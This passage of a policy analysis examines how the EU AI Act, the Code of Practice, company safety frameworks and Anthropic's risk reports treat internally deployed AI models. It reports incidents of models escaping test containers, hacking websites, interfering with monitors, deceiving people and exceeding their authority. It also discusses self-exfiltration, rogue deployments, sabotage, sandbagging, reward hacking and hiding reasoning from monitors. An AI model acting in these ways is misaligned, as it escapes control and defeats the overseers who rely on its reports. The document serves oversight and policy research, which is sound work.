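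Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo interprets this to mean that a company can experiment and train freely until it deploys the result, inside or outside the company. On this interpretation, the exclusion covers a safety test of a new model but not months of routine work with it. The distinction is unclear when staff try out a new model on real tasks partly to find out how well it works. Someone who thinks only release counts as placing a model on the market would extend the exclusion to the whole period of internal use.

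### Three cases

Suppose a developer never releases a model but has its staff use it to write training code. If some of those staff work in the EU, the Commission could plausibly claim, based on recital 97, that the Act covers the model. The claim is much weaker if all the users are outside the EU, because only the provision on outputs could then apply, and it mentions systems rather than models. If the developer trained the model specifically for research, it could also invoke the research exemption in Article 2(6).

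The Commission is in a stronger position if a developer uses a model internally for three months and then releases it in the EU. From the release onwards, the developer is clearly the provider of a general-purpose model. Its duties also extend to risks that arose earlier, since Article 55 covers risks from development. However, the Commission might not be able to enforce these duties during the three months, because the developer might not yet be a provider.

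Plans to release a model can also change, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If the Act covers a model's internal use only when the model is later released, a developer that cancels the release for safety reasons does not have to report on that model.

The Act applies most clearly to an internal variant of a released model, such as a helpful-only version. The Commission's guidelines treat further development by the same provider as part of the same model's life cycle, so removing a model's refusals doesn't create a new model outside the Act. When another company modifies a model, the test in the guidelines is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*. But a new model that the developer pretrains from scratch and keeps in-house falls under the first case,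 even if it has the same brand name.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the Commission has confirmed the Code is adequate for this purpose and that Anthropic has signed it. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. At that time xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

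The Code addresses internal use more directly than the Act does. Its glossary defines the use of a model to include "use of the model by the Signatory". Signatories must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed with developing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

A signatory explains its assessment to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report. Three parts bear on internal use:

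- Measure 7.1 calls for an account of the model's past and expected uses, including any use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The signatory must also describe the versions in use and how their risks and safeguards differ.
- Measure 7.2 calls for a justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.
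- Measure 7.3 calls for documentation of the risk assessment and all security mitigations. It also asks how the signatory intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

Under these measures, a developer would have to tell the AI Office if its staff use a model to write code for the model's successor or to monitor other agents. It would also have to disclose a helpful-only version that staff use. These disclosures are much more specific than the summary that SB 53 requires.

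The main limitation is that the Model Report is due before a signatory places the model on the market, so a signatory can argue that it owes no report on a model it never places there. The Code can't settle that argument, because a voluntary code doesn't extend the scope of the Act. An unreleased model might still appear in the report on a released one. If a developer plans to use its best internal model to improve a product over the next six months, Measure 7.3 seems to require at least a high-level description of that plan.

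Appendix 4.4 requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. The Code thus treats a model as a possible insider, alongside employees and contractors. To comply, a developer would need to limit which people and AI agents can access the weights, and isolate models well enough that they can't send copies of themselves elsewhere. These precautions matter from the first day of internal use, and the developer must describe them in its Model Report.

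The Code is less demanding if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the signatory has already assessed and found acceptable. For example, the signatory doesn't have to arrange an independent external evaluation. The comparison covers safeguards and access to tools as well as capabilities. A minor update to a coding model could qualify, but the same model without its refusal training, or with new permission to change the training code, probably shouldn't. The developer makes this comparison itself, and outsiders have little chance of noticing a mistake about an internal variant.

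### Guidance and enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's guidance covers internal use only briefly. The Commission released its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties took effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). The guidelines and the questions and answers indicate that the Commission wouldn't accept a blanket exemption for internal use. But neither document binds the courts, and neither analyses in detail the case of a frontier model that only the developer's staff use.

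Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their availability in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The maximum fine is far higher than under SB 53. Stan adds that evaluations can take place before release. This could let officials examine internal models, but a developer could still challenge an evaluation by arguing that the Act doesn't yet apply.

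The Commission normally begins by asking for information. Article 91 lets it demand documents that show compliance with Article 55, and if the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models once they are on the market, but not monitoring before release.

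In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, spoke publicly about the requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had received them after their models broke into outside organisations during tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. Officials confirmed in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had briefed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. But the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen listed almost the same topics as the August requests, so she may have been describing those rather than a new round.

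The requests have revived the dispute over Article 2(8). According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts doubt that the Act applies to the incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official said the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

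The official's theory is narrower than the argument from recital 97 because it would bring an internal model under the Act only after the model had escaped. That is too late for a report meant to show that internal use is safe. The theory also does not cover sabotage of AI research, which could do serious damage without any model leaving the company's network. When Hardwareluxx reported on the requests in October, the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty.

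## What do developers already disclose voluntarily?

Much of what the public knows about internal use comes from documents that no law clearly required. Since 2025, Anthropic has published five reports that partly or mainly assess the risks of its models in internal use. Other developers have made narrower disclosures, often in documents that accompany a model release.

### The Seoul commitments

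In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training".

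The commitments don't explicitly mention internal use, but it is part of a model's lifecycle. They also don't define deployment, so a company that counts only release as deployment could finish its assessment the day before release, after its staff had used the model for months.

Other provisions apply more clearly to unreleased models. The companies agreed to invest in safeguards against insider threats and to secure unreleased weights. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

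The companies promised less about publication. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to be open about how it implements the commitments. But a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if the information is too commercially sensitive relative to the benefit to society. It should still share such details with "trusted actors", including its home government. The commitments don't call for a report on any particular model, and they don't specify which details companies should share with trusted actors. Belfield (2025) examines that question in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

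### What the safety frameworks promise

By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published frameworks, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The frameworks differ in how much they cover internal use, and some companies promise to assess a risk without promising to publish the result.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all released models, plus any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D than the models in earlier reports. These internal models must include any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses much greater risks of these kinds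 than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

For each model covered, Anthropic promises to describe the evidence about its capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The company can redact the public version, but it must acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people inside the company could object to a misleading redaction.

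The policy still leaves Anthropic a good deal of discretion. The 30 days begin when the company makes its determination, not when staff start using the model. The test for internal models also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic wouldn't have to report on an unreleased model merely because it was much better than any released one at helping to develop a biological weapon. This omission is odd because staff sometimes use helpful-only models.

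It is also unclear how far anyone could enforce these promises. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and says it uses separate compliance frameworks to handle the definitions in laws such as SB 53. Breaking a promise in the policy would therefore not automatically violate SB 53, which requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents that the company deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. Delaney and colleagues quote its requirement that safeguards be robust to "malicious actors (either internal or external)" and to misalignment. OpenAI has therefore committed, in principle, to considering both main sources of internal risk.

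Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes safeguards for high-stakes internal uses in which a model might well undermine human control, but Delaney and colleagues describe these as illustrative. In September 2025, the company extended its safety-case reviews, previously done before external launches, to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. Such a review could contain much of what an internal-use risk report needs, but the company can review a safety case without publishing it.

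In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold and would limit access to a core research team. This policy reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders, but it treats internal use as the safe alternative to release, so it does little about sabotage by the model or a member of that team.

xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* observes. Benchmarks make a commitment easier to check, because a model either meets a stated score or doesn't. However, a score can't tell readers whether staff have given the model permission to change training code.

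*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%. These grades cover frameworks as a whole rather than internal use specifically, and they predate Anthropic's switch to regular Risk Reports in February 2026.

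### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's first report, a pilot, assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models as of early summer 2025 and did not cover deliberate misuse by people (Anthropic, 2025). According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in both internal and external use, was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse models or were commercially sensitive.

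Anthropic wrote the next report because it was losing confidence in its tests. Its policy at the time required a detailed argument about misalignment only once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. Anthropic had therefore promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

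In the resulting report, published in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 was both its most capable model and the one its staff used most. They relied on it heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. The company again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed with the rating but considered several of the supporting claims weak.

Much of Anthropic's confidence came from Opus 4.6's similarity to earlier models, which had shown no signs of intentional misbehaviour in widespread use, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). METR likewise said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use was thus part of the evidence that internal use was safe. A developer can't offer this evidence for a model it never releases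 and has to rely on evidence from older models, which may be less capable.

Later that month, Anthropic published the first Risk Report under its new policy. It covered several kinds of catastrophic risk rather than sabotage alone, and its appendices dealt with internal monitoring and the security of model weights. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section on automated R&D didn't adequately support its conclusion.

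In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview separately. It called the model the best-aligned it had released, but acknowledged that the model sometimes took concerning actions. The risks it considered included the model copying its own weights out of the company and a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running inside the company without proper authorisation or oversight. Anthropic also listed observations that could change its assessment, which readers can compare with what happens later.

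Anthropic disclosed two internal models in its August 2026 Risk Report. In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. But it was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, a lead that thezvi equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates the difference because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it a full set of general skills.

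Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2. It also raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

Some of the disclosures were embarrassing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop a model from helping to make biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors count as insiders in an internal-use report, so such a report should reveal this kind of failure. The failure continued for about two months after Anthropic published its February report. Anthropic also disclosed that unrestricted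 agents had once had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

These admissions are some evidence that the reports are candid. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but now considers them valuable. He says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but wouldn't have expected Anthropic to choose to disclose them all. He adds that this assumes the company isn't silently leaving out the worst ones. Readers of the public version can't check whether it is.

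### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's August report starts its argument about misalignment with eight ways a model could intentionally do lasting damage, according to thezvi. The list excludes honest mistakes and careless code. A model could underperform broadly on safety research or undermine particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or poison their training data. It could escape with its weights or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

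Anthropic then divides the risk by source into misalignment it already knows about, unknown pervasive misalignment, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Pervasive misalignment affects a wide range of situations, so training or testing would probably expose it. Context-dependent misalignment is narrow enough for tests to miss. For example, a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

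For each source, Anthropic considers three quantities. If *p* is the probability that misalignment of that kind occurs, *h* the harm to expect if it does, and *u* the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent, the total risk is

*R* = *p*₁*h*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃*u*₃

The formula is true by definition, so it can't show that the risk is low. That depends on Anthropic's claims about the three sources, which thezvi paraphrases as follows:

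| Source of risk | How likely or harmful it is | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is low, but Anthropic is less confident | Likely |

Many of these claims depend on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evidence comes from tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving incriminating steps out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. A model that can't hide a plan would probably be caught before it succeeded, because it would have to think about the plan many times, giving monitors many chances to notice.

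Together, the claims imply that the risk is very low, but Anthropic rated it "low" to allow for its increased uncertainty. It also acknowledged that it might be wrong about covert capabilities, which are inherently hard to detect, and that many of its other claims would fail if it was.

This dependence is the main weakness of the argument, because one mistake could affect several terms at once. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and that safeguards would prevent 90% of the resulting harm. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.1, or a thousandth of the potential harm. But in these cases the model has already hidden its misalignment from Anthropic's tests, so it may also be able to evade the monitors. If the safeguards then prevented almost nothing, the risk would be about ten times higher.

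thezvi makes a similar objection. He rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to contain unknown pervasive misalignment, because misalignment of that kind exists only if Anthropic has failed to detect it. He also doubts that the company's monitoring is good enough. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only when similar events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records.

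His other main objection is that ruling out eight pathways doesn't rule out everything else. In his view, most of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, including some corruption of the training process, was incidental to what the models were trying to do. An argument that covers only intentional damage might not rule out a similar incident at Anthropic. Thezvi still finds many of the claims plausible for current models, and thinks "low" would be the right rating even if he accepted all of them. The argument doesn't extend to future models, except where a current model might corrupt its successors.

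### Insiders

Anthropic has said less about how it would guard against threats from its own staff. Its policy used to include a security standard, ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company changed a footnote to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard covered. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

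The current policy refers to the same protections. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry should ensure that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, can't use models to cause a catastrophe. The company says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems analyse them for concerning behaviour by staff as well as models.

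Anthropic doesn't claim to be secure against sophisticated insiders, who are among the people who could do the most damage. A report on sabotage by models covers only one of the two main sources of risk from internal use, but a reader could easily take "very low" to describe the risk from internal use as a whole.

Other developers probably have similar gaps. Delaney and colleagues say that their recommendations go beyond current industry practice "particularly around insider threats". Developers have a good reason to withhold some information, since a detailed account of their defences could help an insider evade them. That reason doesn't apply to simply stating which insiders the defences are meant to stop.

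### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, and the system card for GPT-6 Astra has a short section on internal deployment. Both describe particular safeguards and tests. Anthropic's reports are more ambitious because they try to connect the safeguards to an overall level of risk. Critics such as thezvi can then dispute the claims that link the two.

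A description of monitoring is reassuring only if the agents can't interfere with the monitors. OpenAI's October disclosure, which California cites in its lawsuit, is evidence that agents can. Outsiders may learn more about the company's internal risks from such an admission than from a favourable overall rating.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety reports, system cards or model cards for some of their major launches, according to The Indian Express. Google DeepMind's versions are its nearest public equivalent to Anthropic's Risk Reports. Launch documents like these can contain good evidence about a model's capabilities, and much of it also applies when staff use the model. But a card published at launch comes too late for readers to judge the internal use that preceded it.

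### What remains undisclosed

Differences between companies are hard to measure because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, there is no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models. One company may describe its monitors and another its tests, so readers can't tell whether a company that discloses more is safer or just more open about its practices.

Even Anthropic has not provided some basic figures. In August 2026, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment where it is supposed to run. He also said the company had failed to release logs he had requested. The number of escapes would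 be incomplete evidence, because a company with better monitoring will detect more of them, but it would help outsiders judge whether the incidents Anthropic has described are typical.

Chinese developers have disclosed much less about their models in general. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. The firm found published safety results specific to the model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those 31 had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

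The count includes both tests of dangerous capabilities and ordinary tests, such as whether a model produces toxic output or refuses harmful requests. SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. One of the nine companies, Z.AI, had signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu, so signing has not guaranteed much disclosure.

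These figures cover releases, not internal use, and the companies may have run tests that they didn't publish. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the 3.6% doesn't show how much the two countries differ. The percentage also counts every release equally, though a minor variant of an old model needs less testing than a new frontier model.

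## What should an internal-use risk report contain?

Developers mostly choose what to disclose about internal use, so their accounts are hard to compare. Two groups of researchers proposed remedies in 2026. Delaney and colleagues want each developer to argue that its internal use is acceptably safe, and they list the evidence the argument needs. Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer fifteen questions about their models and how staff use them.

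METR had raised the broader question in a June 2025 post, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* It then tried out an assessment of internal use in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was advancing. The results give some idea of which evidence is useful in practice.

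### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues take their structure from METR. To cause harm, a model or an insider needs the means (the ability to do it, covertly if necessary), a motive (some inclination to do it) and an opportunity (a chance to do it undetected, despite access controls and monitoring).

Because harm requires all three, a developer could in principle make its case by ruling out one. Delaney and colleagues ask for evidence on all of them anyway, so that the argument still holds if new evidence undermines one part. They also want separate arguments for models and for insiders, which makes six sets of evidence. They leave out honest mistakes by models, and harm that insiders could do without using the models.

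**Means.** Evidence of a model's capabilities starts with its results on difficult general benchmarks and on tests of software engineering and AI research, and with measures of how much of the developer's real research it does. The developer should also report how well the model can recognise when it is in a test, carry out cyberattacks, and persuade people to change their minds about safety decisions, because these skills would be especially useful to a misbehaving model.

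The last part of this evidence concerns secrecy. Delaney and colleagues ask how much of a model's reasoning monitors can read, whether that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and whether the model can hide information in ordinary-looking text. They also ask whether training has made the reasoning less informative. In at least two separate incidents, Anthropic accidentally trained models against their written reasoning, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training could teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of the text without changing what it does. Anthropic said it was unsure how much the incident involving Mythos Preview had affected that model's reasoning.

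An insider's means depend on their own skills and on what the model adds. The best evidence of what the model adds comes from controlled experiments that compare people using the internal model with people using public models or ordinary sources. These experiments take a long time, so Delaney and colleagues ask for them only after a significant advance in capability. Developers can also report the internal model's scores on tests of biological, chemical and cyber skills alongside those of public models. It also matters whether the internal model reliably refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff.

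Arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm are the most likely to fail over time, because developers are trying to make their models more capable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. A developer making this kind of argument would therefore have to rely on its agents' weakness at deception and planning, since they could no longer be assumed to be poor programmers.

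Test results can also be misleading. A model may deliberately underperform, or gain new abilities from tools and further training after the test. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once nearly all of them do well on it. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend harder tests, such as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Both proposals also recommend RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that the most capable models may soon score too high on these two tests for the results to be informative.

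**Motive.** Developers can test whether a model is inclined to do harm by setting up "honeypots", in which it appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against their interests. They can also give it conflicting instructions, unfamiliar situations or long tasks to do alone, and look for signs of deception in its internal activity. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in an unintended way, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Developers should also report worrying behaviour during real internal use, even if it was minor and possibly innocent.

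If another company's model turns out to be seriously misaligned, the developer should explain why it doesn't expect the same from its own. Causes such as badly specified rewards aren't unique to one company's methods.

METR relied more on incidents than on tests of models' propensities or artificial demonstrations of misalignment, to which it gave little weight. It collected the incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own testing. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. This suggests that a risk report's log of real incidents is more valuable than its honeypot results, though a developer with poor monitoring will record few incidents.

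The evidence on insiders includes background checks for high-risk roles, violations of security rules (malicious or not), and how the developer handles worrying behaviour by staff. Delaney and colleagues also ask for the number of people the developer flagged, as far as employment and privacy law allows, and count a low number as reassuring. But a low number could also mean that the developer rarely notices worrying behaviour, and they acknowledge that foreign agents are hard to catch even with excellent vetting.

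An internal-use risk report should cover the opportunities a model has to cause harm. The developer should describe what its staff use models for, especially any role in high-stakes decisions such as approving a training run. It should state whether models can run commands, change code or expand their own access, and how much of their code goes into use without human review. It should also explain what its monitors look for, how often they run, who reads the results, what share of known bad actions they catch and how often they raise false alarms. If AI models do some of this monitoring, the developer needs to assess those models too.

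The best evidence that safeguards work comes from trying to defeat them. In a control evaluation, testers give a model a harmful objective and see whether it succeeds despite the full set of safeguards. Developers can also train a model to sabotage or deceive, and check whether their monitoring detects it. Anthropic has done this both with models trained to sabotage overtly and with models trained to deceive.

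To cover insider risk, Delaney and colleagues want the developer to report roughly how many people can query a model, modify it or copy its weights, and how many can use a version with weaker filters. They also want the developer to describe its logging, its approval rules for sensitive operations and any security tests in which an insider has help from a foreign intelligence service. They would put most of this in a confidential annex.

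Arguments about opportunity are strongest when the developer keeps testing its safeguards, but become harder to defend once models surpass people at cybersecurity. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run. This is worrying because motive is the factor developers are least able to measure, and a capable model with bad intentions has good reason to hide them.

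### Fifteen questions for developers

Charnock and colleagues sort their questions into four categories:

- **Capabilities:** How are internal models related to the public ones? How do they score on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research? What share of the computing power that the company spends on running models internally goes to models doing privileged tasks? How do their capabilities differ from those of public models in important areas such as cyberattack?
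- **Usage:** What kinds of task do the models do? Do they typically work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?
- **Safety mitigations:** What safeguards are in place? How has the developer tried to defeat them? How do the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them?
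- **Governance:** Which uses does the developer prohibit? What policies and reporting channels apply to staff? Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond? How does it review and update its practices? How many staff have access, and how senior are they?

Because fifteen answers may be a lot to ask for at once, they prioritise four: which behaviours a developer monitors and how it plans to respond to them, how its internal models differ in capability from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what share of pipeline changes human experts review.

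They chose these partly because reporting on them should take developers little effort. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already have to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, so they need to know which behaviours to look for. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies already cover internal models that go well beyond earlier or public ones, and both companies have begun to describe their safeguards.

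The share of changes that experts review would probably be the most useful addition to a report. It gives outsiders some idea of how likely an error or act of sabotage is to carry over into the next model. Publishing it could also expose weak oversight, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that it may belong in a private summary to regulators. The developer still needs to explain how thorough the reviews are, because it could report 100% even if experts spent only ten seconds on each change.

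Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has been running, but gave these questions lower priority. Leaving out duration is debatable, because a reader could have answers to all fifteen questions and still not know whether staff had used a model for a week or six months.

### Where the proposals agree and differ

Both proposals call for the report to describe how internal models compare with public ones, what staff use the internal models for, how the developer monitors them, whether anyone has tried to defeat the safeguards, and who has access. Both also allow developers to give regulators details that they leave out of the public version.

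The main difference is that Delaney and colleagues require a developer to argue that its internal use is safe, while a developer could answer all of Charnock and colleagues' questions without making that claim. Plain answers are easier to compare across companies and leave less room for persuasive writing. But readers can see from an argument which facts the developer relies on and what would follow if one were wrong. A developer could combine the two formats by using its answers to the fifteen questions as evidence in a safety case.

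The proposals also have different gaps. Delaney and colleagues devote half their framework to insiders, whereas Charnock and colleagues ask about access and staff policies but not about vetting or help with weapons. Charnock and colleagues do ask which uses are prohibited and how the developer revises its rules, which the other framework mostly leaves out. They also cover public models that do privileged work, while Delaney and colleagues ask for detailed reporting only on systems riskier than any the developer has released. Those systems can include a model trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out.

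METR's work is closer to Delaney and colleagues' approach, because it sorts its evidence by the same three factors and reaches a conclusion. METR judged that in February and March 2026 agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, which is one that runs without the company's permission. It also judged that the agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. A company could reach this kind of conclusion about itself and clearly state the limit of what it thinks its models can do.

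METR's experience also supports asking developers for facts that testing can't reveal. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities weren't misleading. In 2026, METR thought monitors could learn a good deal from models' written reasoning, partly because the companies said they hadn't intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. An outside tester with only the finished model would struggle to establish whether that was true.

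### What makes a report credible

Delaney and colleagues ask developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation do something similar, to find gaps in the evidence before an accident reveals them. Counterarguments are particularly useful to readers outside the company, who know less about the system and might not think of the best objection themselves. But a developer can easily choose a weak objection and answer it well, so a good report should also state what evidence would change the conclusion.

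Developers should also state their uncertainty and put limits on it where possible. Delaney and colleagues consider false precision worse than admitting that the evidence is unclear. "We found no misbehaviour" is less informative than the number of tests and the highest rate of misbehaviour that the results can't rule out.

They don't expect every report to include every item on their list. A developer can refer to a recent experiment that is still valid, or report only on the riskiest of several similar models if it explains why the argument extends to the others. They ask developers to explain each omission, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the developer considered a test unnecessary, forgot it, or preferred not to publish it. In its assessment of GPT-5, for example, METR explained that some sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act on its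 own.

A technical annex should contain the prompts, tools and scoring rules for each test. Two developers can report the same score on the same benchmark after giving their models very different amounts of time and help, and only these details would reveal the difference.

### Is it enough to add no meaningful risk?

A safety case needs a standard for what counts as acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues propose that the developer argue internal use poses no meaningfully greater risk than "publicly available AI systems and other tools". Any risk beyond that baseline is called marginal risk.

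There are good reasons to measure risk this way. If anyone can already buy a model that helps with cyberattacks, it would be misleading to blame an equally capable internal model for all the harm such models could do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparison is also easier than estimating the total probability of a catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data about them. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art.

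*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the comparison for existing risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for new risks that AI creates, such as a model escaping human control. It also recommends that developers express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

For internal use, the test is therefore most useful for assessing misuse by insiders. If a public model already gives the same help with a dangerous task, an employee gains little from the internal one. The test is harder to apply to sabotage of AI research. Sabotage is mainly a risk of internal use, so almost all of that risk is marginal, and the test is strict when applied properly. But a developer might compare only the models and conclude that an internal model adds no risk because it is as well behaved as a public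 one, even though it has far more access. Delaney and colleagues list expanded access among the sources of added risk, so they would reject this argument.

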